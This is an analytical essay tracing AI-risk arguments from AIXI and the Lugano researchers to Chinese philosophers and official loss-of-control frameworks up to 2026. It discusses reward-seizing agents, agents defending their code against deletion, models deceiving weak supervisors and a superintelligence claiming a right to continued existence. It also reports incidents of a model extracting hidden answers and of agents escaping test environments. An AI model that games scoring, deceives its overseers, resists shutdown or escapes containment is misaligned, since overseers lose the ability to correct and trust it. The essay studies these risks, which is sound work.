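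The argument assumes, among other things, that the agent is at least as good as people at forming hypotheses about an unfamiliar environment. If the assumptions hold, a sufficiently advanced agent would outcompete people for resources such as energy and leave them unable to grow food, according to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*. In an article for The Decoder, the researchers wrote that humanity would probably not survive if such an agent were deployed. An agent that already controls its reward can still use more energy to make that control slightly more secure, much as Bostrom's paperclip machine recounts its paperclips.

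Cohen and colleagues also discussed remedies and their concerns about each. An agent could optimise only for the near future, imitate people, avoid risks, infer people's goals from their behaviour, or choose at random among fairly good actions instead of always taking the best one.

These results assume that the agent pursues reward, and this is the weakest point in applying them to real systems. AIXI pursues reward by definition. Developers use rewards to adjust a trained system's behaviour, but the system may end up with habits or goals that have little to do with the reward signal. METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol extracting hidden answers, which showed that a real model will exploit the way people score it but does not establish that the model pursues a high score for its own sake.

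### An agent outside its own world

AIXI is also impossible to build, because no computer could check every program. Hutter called this uncomputability the theory's major drawback and developed a limited version that does better than any other agent restricted to computing time t and program length l. But this version's own computing time grows in proportion to t × 2^l. For programs of up to 1,000 bits (125 bytes), the factor 2^l is about 10^301. Legg conceded that no attempt to scale the theory down had come close to AIXI's power, and recommended the theory mainly as a tool for studying superintelligent machines.

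Ring and Orseau gave a similar defence of studying uncomputable agents. They argued that only such an agent is guaranteed to find the best strategy, and that this helps in working out the limits of computable agents. The defence works fairly well for wireheading, because a system doesn't need unlimited intelligence to notice a shortcut. It is less convincing for claims about exactly when an agent will cheat.

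A deeper objection is that AIXI isn't part of the world it acts on. Wyeth and Hutter compare it to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't think the game is running his mind. Nothing in the environment can overwrite AIXI's way of choosing actions. Strictly, then, AIXI can't represent a person deleting its code, which is the situation that matters for the control argument. Ring and Orseau had to place the agent's code inside the environment before they could ask whether an agent would protect itself.

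*Embedded Agency* (2019) contrasts AIXI with agents that exist inside their environments. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes a related failure that occurs when two AIXI agents meet. Each is part of the other's environment, but AIXI considers only environments that a computer could at least approximate from below, and AIXI itself isn't in that class. Neither agent therefore has the true environment among its hypotheses.

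Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American AI risk organisation, gave the best-developed answer. They added an imaginary device called a reflective oracle to the machines that AIXI considers, so that its hypotheses can include agents like itself. Wyeth and Hutter think this version may be underappreciated, partly because a computer can approximate it step by step. Its serious limitation is that it still assumes unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how such an agent would treat the chance to improve itself, which is central to the superintelligence argument.

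Wyeth and Hutter tested a simpler change, in which the agent uses the same rules to explain its own actions and its percepts. They proved that an opponent who chooses the agent's actions can keep it from settling on the right rule even in a trivial environment, where each percept repeats the last action. After a standard correction to the probabilities, the agent learns to predict any deterministic environment, even with an opponent choosing its actions. But the agent would normally choose its own actions, and Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether the uncorrected version would ever choose a sequence that makes it fail.

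### What the Lugano researchers had read

Legg was thinking about superhuman machines before he arrived in Lugano. According to a profile in TIME, he read Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* while working as a software engineer, and estimated a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2028. He took the prediction seriously enough to return to university, which led him to IDSIA.

Legg's thesis also shows what he knew about AI risk by 2008. He quoted Good's 1965 passage on the intelligence explosion, named Bostrom as someone who had warned of the dangers, and called the American Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence perhaps the premier organisation for developing powerful AI safely. The institute, which later became MIRI, employed Yudkowsky. Legg added an engineering argument that human intelligence isn't the limit, since wires on a chip carry signals 4 million times faster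 than the brain's nerve fibres. In his closing discussion, he warned that it would be too late to prepare once intelligent machines seemed imminent. But he didn't derive that warning from AIXI or mention an agent that seizes its reward.

Influence also went in the other direction, from Hutter's work to the Singularity Institute. Legg reported that the institute listed this work among its core readings, and that a doctoral student associated with the institute was examining whether AIXI could help in studying safety.

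Hutter's 2000 and 2003 papers present AIXI as a solution to problems such as prediction and strategic games. He must have known of the English-language debate by 2008, since he supervised Legg's thesis and, according to Legg, read his work carefully.

It is harder to tell whether Schmidhuber's ideas arose independently. In the *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, he dated his first papers on recursive self-improvement to 1987. That was 22 years after Good's paper and long before Legg came to Lugano, but the date doesn't show whether he had read Good. He also quoted his own paper about "provably friendly AIs". Legg's thesis links the phrase "Friendly AI" to Yudkowsky, so Schmidhuber had probably encountered the American debate, at least second-hand, by the time he wrote that paper.

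The Lugano group therefore didn't discover the core arguments independently. They added a precise model that other people could use to check those arguments and find exceptions, such as the knowledge-seeking agent.

Legg kept this concern after moving from Switzerland to University College London. Wood (2009) reports in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* that Legg ended a talk on Halloween 2009 with what he called "the Halloween Scenario" for the early 2020s. In 2010 he founded the AI company DeepMind with Demis Hassabis, whom he had met in London, and Mustafa Suleyman. He went on to lead its technical safety team for AGI and, according to TIME, recruited Hutter in 2019.

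### Schmidhuber's dissent

Schmidhuber accepts much of the superintelligence argument. In the 2011 interview, he said there was a high chance that within a few decades an AI at or below human level would improve itself to massively superhuman intelligence in hours or days. He replied "Low for the next few months" when asked how likely badly made AI was to wipe people out.

He disagreed mainly about what anyone could do. He argued that once somebody publishes a practical recipe for a self-improving machine, many users will give their machines many different goals, some of which will conflict with human ones. Physical laws and available resources will then decide which machines multiply, and the survivors will define good values in hindsight. He concluded that attempts to ensure that only friendly AIs exist "seem doomed". One reader replied that someone who found such a recipe shouldn't publish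 it.

By 2017 Schmidhuber sounded more reassuring, as in an interview in The Hindu headlined *AIs won't really rule us, they will be very interested in us*. Interest in people would not necessarily protect them, since a scientist can be very interested in an animal and still dissect it, as Dneprov's Siema meant to do with her maker. Schmidhuber's own argument from 2011 also makes the reassurance harder to accept. If competition decides which goals survive, machines interested in people will last only if that interest helps them compete, or at least doesn't hold them back.

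## Chinese philosophers on superintelligence

The Lugano researchers read the American debate in English, but in China a popular version reached ordinary readers in translation in 2015, before most of the philosophers in this section had published on the subject. In January, the American blogger Tim Urban published a long post about the road to superintelligence. A Chinese translation appeared in February and spread on the messaging app WeChat. William Wang (2015), a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, attacked the post that June in a magazine for Chinese computer scientists. In *奇点理论* ("Singularity Theory"), he complained that Urban had a degree in politics and had drawn graphs by hand without sources or real data. He traced the idea to Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil and asked whether it was science or junk.

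Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had come out the year before. Chinese scholars could read it in English, so a Chinese author who wrote before the translation appeared could still have been influenced by it. A Chinese text would have to be much older than Bostrom's book to count as clearly independent.

### Chinese texts before the philosophers

Some Chinese writing about machines is too old to have come from the English-speaking world. *Fleeting Forces and Clever Machinations*, the introduction to a book on AI in China, cites descriptions from the Warring States period (475–221 BC) of self-driving carriages and mechanical birds that spied on enemies. It links these inventions to worries about destruction beyond human control, but a spying bird is dangerous mainly because of the army that sends it. The *Zhuangzi*, a Daoist classic from about that time, has a gardener who carries water by jar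 and refuses a labour-saving machine. He fears that using clever devices will give him a scheming mind, not that the machine might do something he can't stop.

The superintelligence argument appears in Chinese by 2015, in an article by Huang Tiejun, a computer scientist at Peking University. According to *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, Huang saw no fundamental barrier to a "superbrain" that surpasses the human brain, and he listed recursive self-improvement among its advantages. He was hopeful but admitted that "whether we'll encounter angels or devils remains to be seen". He ended with a sentence by Alan Turing, which he had translated into Classical Chinese. The quotation shows that he knew at least some of the English-language literature, so the article can't count as an independent origin.

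The June 2016 essay *“强人工智能”将如何改变世界* ("How Will 'Strong AI' Change the World?") gives a sceptical reply. It argues that machines built under present conditions won't escape control, except in the way that aircraft, dams and nuclear plants sometimes do. It borrows Stuart Russell's proposal to turn human values into program code, then treats the matter as the older political problem of how to keep a few people from using technology to damage everyone else's freedom and dignity. This is closer to Dubarle's worry about the governing machine than to Wiener's worry about a machine given the wrong purpose.

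### Zhao Tingyang and the self-aware machine

In a long essay, Zhao Tingyang, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, treats superintelligence as a threat to human existence. He also covers nearer-term problems, including unemployment, AI weapons and people's growing estrangement from one another. *The Bostrom of China?*, by Jeffrey Ding, introduced a translation of the essay to English readers. Ding was then a graduate student working at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, which may explain the comparison in the title.

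Zhao's argument about superintelligence goes roughly like this.

1. A machine isn't dangerous just because it outdoes people. A program that beats everyone at the board game Go threatens nobody.
2. Today's computers follow rules that people gave them. More power makes them better at following those rules but doesn't let them step outside them.
3. A machine that could reflect on its own system could replace the rules.
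4. It would then put its own needs first. If people had installed a code of ethics that got in its way, it would delete the code much as a computer user deletes a virus.

Zhao (2019), in *How Could AI Develop Its Self-consciousness?*, adds that such a machine would be especially hard to limit if it invented its own general language, as flexible as human speech. Zhou, reviewing Zhao's 2022 book in *The Myth or Elegy of Artificial Intelligence by Tingyang Zhao*, explains that the machine could use this language to reinterpret and rebuild every other program.

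This version of the control argument adds the condition that people lose control when the machine becomes self-aware. The condition is doubtful, because Zhao's third step requires only that the machine can change its own rules, which is a different ability from having a self. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, for example, can rewrite its whole program, and nothing in its design requires it to be self-aware.

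Zhao's first step, that people can control any machine that lacks self-awareness, is weaker still. Lem's regulator gets around the human veto and Wiener's war machine sacrifices its own side, yet neither has a self. If Zhao were right, both examples would have to be flawed, and he doesn't explain how. He also leaves almost no room for the value-specification argument.

The premise that only something with a self could rebel isn't distinctively Chinese either. Baranowsky had used it to reassure his West German readers that robots would stay slaves, whereas Zhao uses it to warn against one particular kind of machine. Perhaps both men found the premise natural, and that kind of shared bias makes agreement between distant authors less impressive.

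Zhao also advises against giving machines human feelings and values, because people fight over them. If a superintelligence must exist, he would prefer it to have no desires, and he compares such a mind to the Buddhist ideal. But a machine with no preferences would have no reason to carry out any task. As soon as someone sets it to cure a disease or run a power grid, it prefers some outcomes to others, and we again have to ask whether its preferences are the right ones.

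### The bomb in the program

Zhao's best-known remedy is a self-destruct device inside the machine that would go off if the machine tried to alter its own programming or remove the device. He names it after the logician Kurt Gödel, reasoning that every system has loopholes it can't close.

Gödel's theorem states that any consistent set of axioms that covers basic arithmetic, and whose theorems a computer could list, leaves some true statements unprovable. It doesn't follow that a machine can't find and disable a particular piece of code. Zhao himself calls the device a philosophical fancy. A machine could also leave the bomb in its own program untouched and get around it by designing a successor, as Good's ultraintelligent machine does.

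Zhao raises a different difficulty. People might come to depend on the machine for their survival, and setting off the bomb would then be a catastrophe too. Butler made a similar point about dependence in 1863. Zhao concludes that the only sure protection is to prohibit AI that can reflect on itself.

A ban would have to hold everywhere, since a country that stopped alone might fall behind the others. Zhao's answer comes from his own political philosophy of *tianxia*, "all under heaven", a world political order that includes every country and puts avoiding mutual harm ahead of each member's gain. Zhou reports that Zhao considers it the only system able to manage the world's technological risks. But the ban would then depend on a political change that may be harder to bring about than a technical one.

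The ban itself rests on *shengsheng*, a term from the *Book of Changes* that means roughly the continued flourishing of life. Zhao reads early Chinese accounts of farming tools, boats and houses as showing that people invented things to secure their future. On this view, no one may build a technology that could end the species, however useful it might be. This premise does come from a Chinese source, and it rules out weighing a chance of extinction against large benefits. But it gives no reason to think that AI could cause extinction, and Zhao relies on Turing and Gödel for that claim.

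### Zeng Yi and adaptation on both sides

Zeng Yi, an AI researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who also writes on philosophy and ethics, wants to give machines the sense of self that Zhao wants to forbid. *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society*, by Zeng, Feifei Zhao (a different Zhao) and colleagues (2025), begins with the control argument in a form that Bostrom's readers would recognise. Developers now train models partly by having people rate their answers, but those ratings become unreliable once a system is much cleverer than the people giving them. One proposed solution is to have a weaker AI supervise a stronger one. OpenAI researchers tried this by training GPT-4 under the supervision of a model about as capable as GPT-2, and recovered much of GPT-4's ability. Zeng and colleagues object that a strong model may learn to deceive its weak supervisor,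 and that a real superintelligence may have no motive to keep learning from one.

Zeng and colleagues propose two kinds of safeguard. The first is outside supervision, in which automatic tools look for mismatches between the system's values and human ones, and people keep the final decision. The second shapes the AI itself. Developers would first give it a sense of itself, including an awareness of its actions' effects. It would then learn to infer what others think and feel, and finally to care about their interests as its own. They compare this to bringing up a child and insist that it must happen while people can still control the system.

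Zeng and colleagues don't rely on empathy alone, because they recognize that a machine that understands people well can manipulate them better as well as help them better. Zhao Tingyang would presumably add that a self gives the machine interests to defend. Their disagreement could matter in practice, because a developer can't both build a sense of self into a system and ban systems that have one. Neither Zeng nor Zhao has much evidence about what a self-aware machine would do. Zeng and colleagues draw an analogy with mammals, whose moral feelings, they suggest, grew out of care for their young. But that care evolved over millions of years, and a machine that learns to describe empathy, or to act it out in a test, may not have acquired the motive behind it.

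Zeng and colleagues use the word "co-alignment" because they think people should change their values too, until humans and AI can accept a common set. They expect a superintelligence to ask for rights of its own, such as privacy, dignity and continued existence, and they see no reason why it should keep to conventional human values. Their principles for humans include respect for an AI's privacy, and their principles for AI include altruism and ensuring safety.

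This goes beyond Bostrom and Russell, who ask how to make machines serve human interests. It also creates a problem that Zeng and colleagues don't solve. People's values might shift over twenty years of living with machines that are far better at persuasion than they are. An outside observer might struggle to tell whether the people had reached a fair compromise with the machines or slowly given in to them, and the people would approve of the result either way. Lem objected that a society's goals change while its machine's goals stay fixed. If the machine helps to change the society's goals, comparing the two sets of goals no longer shows whether anything has gone wrong.

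Zeng and colleagues admit that nothing guarantees harmony. They say that successful adaptation would give a superintelligence "good reasons" to live peacefully with people, but the orthogonality thesis implies that a machine could understand those reasons perfectly and still not act on them. Zeng has said publicly that nobody yet has a practical way to keep superintelligence safe and that the world isn't ready for it. In *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI*, Zeng and Sun (2023) had already asked people in China whether strong AI can and should be developed.

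Other Chinese authors reach similar conclusions about humans and AI living together. Wang and Ma, in *From a Homo-intelligence Society to a Hetero-intelligence Society*, argue that a harmonious society of several kinds of intelligence is possible. They base this on evolutionary theory, game theory and functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by what it does and so could exist in a machine as well as in a brain. The word "harmonious" might suggest Confucian thinking to an English-speaking reader, and Chinese tradition may have influenced the conclusion, but the argument mostly uses ideas from elsewhere.

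A Chinese book described by Fudan University comes closer to the value-specification argument than Zhao or Zeng does. Its author argues that the greatest threat is a superintelligence's "autonomous logic", not malevolence. Even a system with aligned values could bring down civilisation by pursuing human goals without limit, which is the same danger as in Bostrom's paperclip story. The author names the ideal machine after *fenggu* ("wind and bone"), a traditional Chinese notion.

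### Song's explanation of the calm

Bing Song, who runs the Berggruen Institute's China centre in Beijing, has suggested several reasons why Chinese thinkers seemed less frightened of superintelligence than Western ones. She gives them in an essay in Noema and in a book of philosophers' essays that she edited.

- Confucianism, Daoism and Buddhism don't place human beings above the rest of nature. Confucians and Daoists describe people as one part of a whole with heaven and earth, and Buddhists teach the equality of all sentient beings.
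- People have always lived alongside beings more capable than themselves. Daoist stories are full of immortals, and an AI could be one more.
- The *Book of Changes* treats constant change as the normal state of the world.
- Many Chinese philosophers doubt that machine intelligence will exceed the human kind.

She adds that all three traditions put self-cultivation first, so thinkers trained in them respond to a new danger by asking what people should change in themselves.

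The first reason does not weaken the control argument. Someone who ranks humans no higher than cranes has just as much reason to expect a faster machine to finish before anyone intervenes. But she may judge the loss differently. If all sentient beings matter equally, a machine that turned the Earth into paperclips would do more harm than it would if only humans mattered, because it would kill the cranes too. If she also thinks the machine's flourishing matters, the loss might seem smaller to her. So the premise could make her more or less concerned.

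In her essay, Song uses respect for nature to support both calm about AI and restraint of it. She writes that because AI isn't a natural development, respecting nature may require people to guide and sometimes suppress AI, and that many philosophers in China have been advocating this.

The immortals are reassuring only if they mean well. Zhao uses a less comforting story from the novel *Journey to the West*, in which the gods can't stop the Monkey King from rampaging through heaven. They think him dangerous even after they have him imprisoned under a mountain. He stops being a threat only when he attains Buddhahood. Zhao takes this as a warning against creating a Monkey King in the first place.

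Openness to change might well make people calmer about a danger, but calm doesn't reduce the danger. Song quotes Richard Wilhelm, the German missionary who translated the *Book of Changes*: "There is no situation without a way out." If that were literally true, no loss of control could be permanent. But extinction has no way out, and the control argument is partly about situations like that.

Unlike the other three reasons, the last one contradicts a core argument. If machines can't exceed people, the superintelligence argument fails, though Wiener's wrong-purpose argument still holds because it requires only a machine that is too fast to interrupt. This doubt could explain the calm on its own, since people rarely fear something they don't expect to happen. To find out whether the old traditions make a difference, one would have to look at Chinese thinkers who expect superintelligence, or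 at least take it seriously.

Zhao is alarmed, and Zeng warns of irreversible catastrophe. Han Shuifa of Peking University acknowledges in *人工智能时代的人文主义* ("Humanism in the Age of Artificial Intelligence", 2019) that a superintelligence might rule, enslave or even destroy humanity. He is still optimistic, because he expects people to keep up by raising their own intelligence and directing their own evolution. Song attributes calm to a philosophy that refuses to put humans first, and Han's position, which he calls humanism, is nearly the opposite. Three authors are a small sample, but none of them is calm for the reason Song gives.

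Her account may still hold for other philosophers. It is less likely to hold for the Chinese public, since she concedes that human-centred thinking is common in rapidly industrialising China. She gives no figures for panic in either part of the world. She also reports plenty of worry about other things, with Confucian scholars the most alarmed, because robots that look after the elderly threaten the family ties on which Confucian ethics rests.

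### What the authors took and what they added

These philosophers are unlikely to have taken up AI risk independently. According to *Intelligence and Wisdom*, the Berggruen Institute's press release for the Chinese edition of Song's book, the Los Angeles-based institute had been holding workshops with philosophers and AI scientists in China since late 2017. It gave them questions to answer, including which human values an AI should learn, which was already the central question of alignment research. The seventeen contributors to the March 2020 edition were therefore responding to a debate that others had brought to them. Song (2021), also titled *Intelligence and Wisdom*, is a shorter English edition. Its publisher describes it as the reflections of nine leading Chinese philosophers, though two of the nine, Stephen Angle and Roger Ames, are American specialists in Chinese thought.

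The table lists the main sources on which three of the authors drew.

| Author | Western sources | Chinese sources | Relation to the core arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao Tingyang | Turing, Gödel, Asimov, Kant | *Book of Changes*, *Zhuangzi*, *Journey to the West*, *tianxia* | Control argument, imported and changed |
| Zeng and colleagues | Bostrom, Russell, Turing, Descartes, OpenAI | Wang Yangming | Superintelligence and control arguments, imported and changed |
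| Song | Wilhelm | *Book of Changes*, Laozi, Zhuangzi, Mencius, Buddhist teaching | Local reply to imported arguments |

Zeng's case is the clearest. He and his colleagues define superintelligence in Bostrom's words, repeat his comparison between humans and gorillas, and take their statement of the problem from OpenAI. Their 57 references include no Chinese work on AI from before 2023. Their only old Chinese source is the Ming dynasty philosopher Wang Yangming, whose teaching on good and evil they apply to machines. In their account, an AI has neither good nor evil before training and acquires both from human data. Training by human ratings is then supposed to teach it to tell them apart, but they think it can't do this without real understanding. They use Wang to describe what present methods lack, but their new premise, that human values must change as well, comes from their picture of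 a shared future society and not from him.

It is harder to tell whether Zhao's ideas arose independently. He uses the word "singularity", which came into AI through Vinge and Kurzweil, so he had at least indirect contact with the English-language debate. But his self-awareness condition is a real change from Bostrom, whose paperclip machine does not need to be self-aware, and *shengsheng* gives him a separate reason for a ban. He therefore offers some support for the view that superintelligent machines would be dangerous, but hardly any for the claim that a badly stated goal is enough to make them so.

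A statement by the computer scientist Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University looks more like a rediscovery. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* quotes him as saying that people who want intelligent machines "cannot make them completely obey human 'control'". In 1960, Wiener had said almost the same about slaves. The two statements share no unusual wording that would suggest borrowing, and any engineer might have the same thought. But Zhang had spent two years at the University of Illinois, so he could easily have come across Wiener's ideas.

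By 2025 Chinese philosophers were also borrowing from one another. In an article in China's leading social science journal, Yang Qingfeng of Fudan University rejects the idea that AI develops smoothly from narrow tools to superintelligence. He describes three breaks along the way and uses the phrase "existential upgrade", in quotation marks, for the last. Zhao had used that phrase for the moment when a machine becomes a new kind of being, so Yang very probably took it from him. In another 2025 paper, *Catastrophic Risks of Super-Intelligence and Pluralistic Countermeasures*, Yang reviewed the Canadian researcher Yoshua Bengio's proposal for a "scientist AI" and found that critics often consider it too idealistic.

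## Loss of control and alignment in Chinese official and scientific documents

Zhao Tingyang and Zeng Yi disagreed about whether a superintelligence should have a self. Chinese officials have taken up the more practical question of how people can keep AI systems under control, and President Xi Jinping raised it in a speech in July 2026. Officials rarely name a source for this worry in their documents, so tracing its origin means comparing dates and wording and looking at who advised them.

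### Words with several meanings

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both "safety", protection against accidents, and "security", protection against enemies. In February 2025, Chinese institutions presented a declaration in English and Chinese, which is reprinted in Singer, Elmgren and Guest's *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (2025). In the English version, they ask governments to improve "AI safety" and, in the next sentence, to set up "AI security research networks". The Chinese version uses *anquan* in both places. So when a Chinese official's words are translated as "AI safety", the official may mean loss of control over AI, foreign hacking or forbidden political opinions.

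*Kekong* (可控), "controllable", is ambiguous too. In Chinese technology policy, the longer phrase *zizhu kekong* (自主可控) usually refers to technology that China can build and run without depending on foreign suppliers. An official who calls for controllable AI may therefore be worried about reliance on American chips rather than about humans losing control of AI.

*Shikong* (失控), "loss of control", is less ambiguous, so it is better evidence that an official has the control argument in mind. Researchers also use *duiqi* (对齐), "lining up", for alignment, but official warnings are mostly about control.

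### The national plan and the engineers' paper

The State Council's national AI plan of July 2017 called for AI that was *anquan* (safe or secure), reliable and *kekong* (controllable). MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo that collects Chinese statements in favour of international coordination, begins its record with this plan. But the three adjectives could equally describe a power station, so they don't show that anyone in the State Council had imagined a machine that people could not stop. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20*, a newsletter from a research group based in Beijing and Singapore, treats the same slogan in a 2025 essay as a sign of concern about loss of control. Officials had been repeating the slogan for about eight years by then, so its use reveals little about what the essay's writer feared.

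Wang Yanyu of the Chinese Academy of Sciences' institute for the history of science was more explicit in *人工智能风险研究* ("Research on AI Risk", 2020). He treated strong AI as the major risk of the future and doubted that ethical rules or self-regulation by companies would contain it. He wanted scholars to found a new field to study the problem. His keywords include *zhihui zhishi* (致毁知识), "knowledge that leads to destruction", which is not one of Bostrom's terms and is broad enough to include nuclear physics.

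In June 2021 seven researchers, including Huang Tiejun and the computer scientist Gao Wen, published a much more detailed paper, *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), in the journal of the Chinese Academy of Engineering. They made the self-improvement version of the superintelligence argument and warned that a system's good behaviour in early tests would not show whether it would still obey once it was stronger. They called this problem the "treacherous turn", Bostrom's term. They also discussed his four ways of choosing a machine's motives: stating rules or goals directly, limiting its ambitions, starting with a system whose motives are already acceptable and making it more intelligent, or giving it a procedure for working out the right standard by itself. As an example of a stated goal going wrong, they described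 a machine that has to make people smile and does so by stimulating their muscles. They cited Bostrom, and the same example appears in his *Superintelligence*, which also points to borrowing.

They did cite Bostrom, and they owed him more than a count of their references would suggest. Of the 23 references, fourteen are to Chinese authors or institutions and only three are to Western works on AI risk: Bostrom's book, Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* and the 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. (Asimov's *I, Robot* would make a fourth.) But many of the Chinese references concern matters such as rocket failures and the law on high-speed share trading, while the paper draws on Bostrom at least five times, in most of the passages relevant to its core arguments.

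Some of the paper is new. It proposes separating the part of a system that judges values from the part that acts, and checking every action against rules written by hand. "Trusted computing", a defence against malicious code, would interrupt any action that failed the check. This proposal borrows from computer security. It is open to the same objection that the paper raises against Asimov's laws of robotics, that nobody can define "harm" for every situation. The paper also ties the treacherous turn to a machine becoming conscious, much as Zhao did.

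Liu and colleagues complained that Chinese academics and companies cared more about developing AI than about making AGI safe. If they were right, concern about AGI safety was not yet common among Chinese researchers in 2021, seven years after Bostrom's book.

That same year, an advisory committee to the science ministry published ethical norms in which it asked developers to keep AI "always under human control". Xue Lan, a policy scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, chaired the committee. Singer and colleagues see the norms as the first significant sign of concern in Chinese policy about catastrophic risk.

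### From a future possibility to a present trend

The most explicit official warnings come from TC260, a committee under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main internet and AI regulator. TC260 writes many of China's technical AI standards and has published a version of its AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024. According to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, the 2024 version was the first to explicitly describe a future loss of control.

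| Date | Speaker or document | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Zhang Jun, ambassador to the United Nations | AI must not turn into a "runaway wild horse", and people must be able to press a stop button |
| September 2024 | Framework 1.0 | Future AI might obtain resources, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and compete with people for control |
| September 2025 | Framework 2.0 | This might follow a sudden leap in intelligence; a new principle calls for "preventing loss of control" |
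| May 2026 | Policy on AI agents by three government bodies | "Operational loss of control" is a security risk |
| July 2026 | Xi Jinping | Governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" |
| September 2026 | Framework 3.0 | AI already shows a trend towards recursive self-improvement |

Zhang's horse is an ordinary Chinese figure of speech that anyone might apply to a machine. The 2024 list is more specific, and most of the behaviour on it fits instrumental convergence. Self-awareness is also on the list but isn't part of that idea, and the drafters may have taken it from Chinese writers such as Zhao or from films.

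The drafters added remedies in version 2.0. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes an appendix on trustworthy AI that puts human control first and reserves the final decision for people. In "extreme situations", operators could use circuit breakers or "one-click control".

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) says in its preface that AI is already speeding up its own development through *ziwo digui tisheng* (自我递归提升, "recursive self-improvement"), a phrase very probably translated from English. It asks whether the speed and direction of the technology will go beyond what people can foresee and control, and calls for vigilance. Two years earlier, TC260 had described only a future possibility. Yet the 2026 framework's principles open by calling the promotion of AI innovation the "first priority" (第一要务).

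The official texts adopt the conclusion of the control argument more fully than its reasoning. One-click control works only if somebody knows when to click and still wants to, and the people overseeing Good's and Lem's imaginary machines did not. The May 2026 policy comes closer to addressing this difficulty. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that the policy requires developers to get better at discovering improper behaviour by agents, as well as at stopping it and recovering from it. Wiener had warned in 1960 that people might discover a machine's improper behaviour too late.

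Xi's speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026 drew on earlier Chinese documents. He wanted AI "always under human control", a phrase from the 2021 norms. He also called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response, as the Politburo, the Communist Party's leading body, had done in April 2025. His speechwriters could have written this part of the speech from Chinese sources alone, so any borrowing from abroad would have happened earlier.

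### How the ideas reached Beijing

Some of these ideas reached China through books. The engineers of 2021 listed English editions of Bostrom and Tegmark, so specialists did not have to wait for translations. Personal contact probably mattered more for policy. Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, taught at American universities for decades before he moved to Tsinghua in 2004. In October 2023 he founded the International Dialogues on AI Safety with the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua, and Stuart Russell, who wrote *Human Compatible*. Leading Chinese scientists discuss AI risk at this forum, and Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) lists meetings in Oxford, Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London.

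Yao, Zhang and Xue also co-wrote *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), a widely read warning in *Science*. It listed "an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems" among the dangers, and Tsinghua published a full Chinese translation. The article came out in May 2024, less than four months before TC260 first described a loss of control. The timing is consistent with influence but doesn't prove it. Three of the article's authors worked in Beijing, so it isn't a purely Western text.

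The idea of a national AI safety institute also spread to China from abroad. In November 2023, Britain and the United States announced government AI safety institutes at a summit that China attended. At a Beijing conference the following June, several Chinese panellists welcomed the idea of a Chinese institute in reply to comments by Tegmark. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) debuted in Paris in February 2025. Singer and colleagues found no sign that it had its own budget, research staff or Chinese-language website, and concluded that its main job was to represent China abroad.

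The association's English name puts safety before development, while its Chinese name reverses the order. The English text of its founding declaration calls for "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks. In Chinese, the signatories ask for early warning of such systems but don't mention thresholds, so foreign readers saw a slightly firmer proposal than Chinese readers did.

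Within China, the most direct route to the leadership was through Zheng Nanning, the AI scientist who briefed the Politburo in April 2025. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on that summer's World AI Conference, he later warned about recursive self-improvement, more than a year before TC260 used the idea in version 3.0. Because the warning came after the briefing, it doesn't show what he told the Politburo.

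Concordia AI itself carries ideas both into and out of China. It organizes safety discussions there, one of its staff helped write the *International AI Safety Report* led by Bengio, and its founder, Brian Tse, contributed to the English translation of the 2021 paper. Much of what English-speaking readers know about Chinese views of AI risk comes through this one group, which wants the two sides to cooperate.

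By 2026 officials could also learn about loss of control from the news. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for vigilance about models that escape their test environments and attack real systems. In July OpenAI's agents had escaped and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and in August Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had bypassed a test enclosure at Britain's AI Security Institute. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reports that two weeks after Wang's remarks, a foreign ministry spokesman responded to American AI researchers' warnings by calling for safeguards to keep AI from "getting out of control".

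Singer and colleagues describe some ideas spreading into China from abroad and others "organically developing" there, and they end by recommending "parallel evolution". Their own chronology better supports the view that the ideas spread from abroad. They date expert concern in China to the late 2010s, several years after Bostrom's book came out, and most of the people they name had close foreign ties. The local developments were mainly ways of putting the ideas into practice, such as standards committees and industry pledges.

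### What officials mean by safety

Sheehan and Singer, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, read the frameworks as a sign of growing official concern. The drafters released version 2.0 during a domestic cybersecurity week rather than waiting for the United Nations meetings a week later, so they were probably writing for Chinese regulators and companies. Such documents can also lead to firm rules. Four months after the first framework, TC260 published a draft plan of the technical standards needed to carry it out, and standards for labelling AI-generated content have since taken effect.

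But the frameworks aren't binding, and version 2.0 lists nearly thirty risks without showing which ones matter most to the leadership. Sheehan and Singer themselves point out that control of politically sensitive content has driven China's binding AI rules so far.

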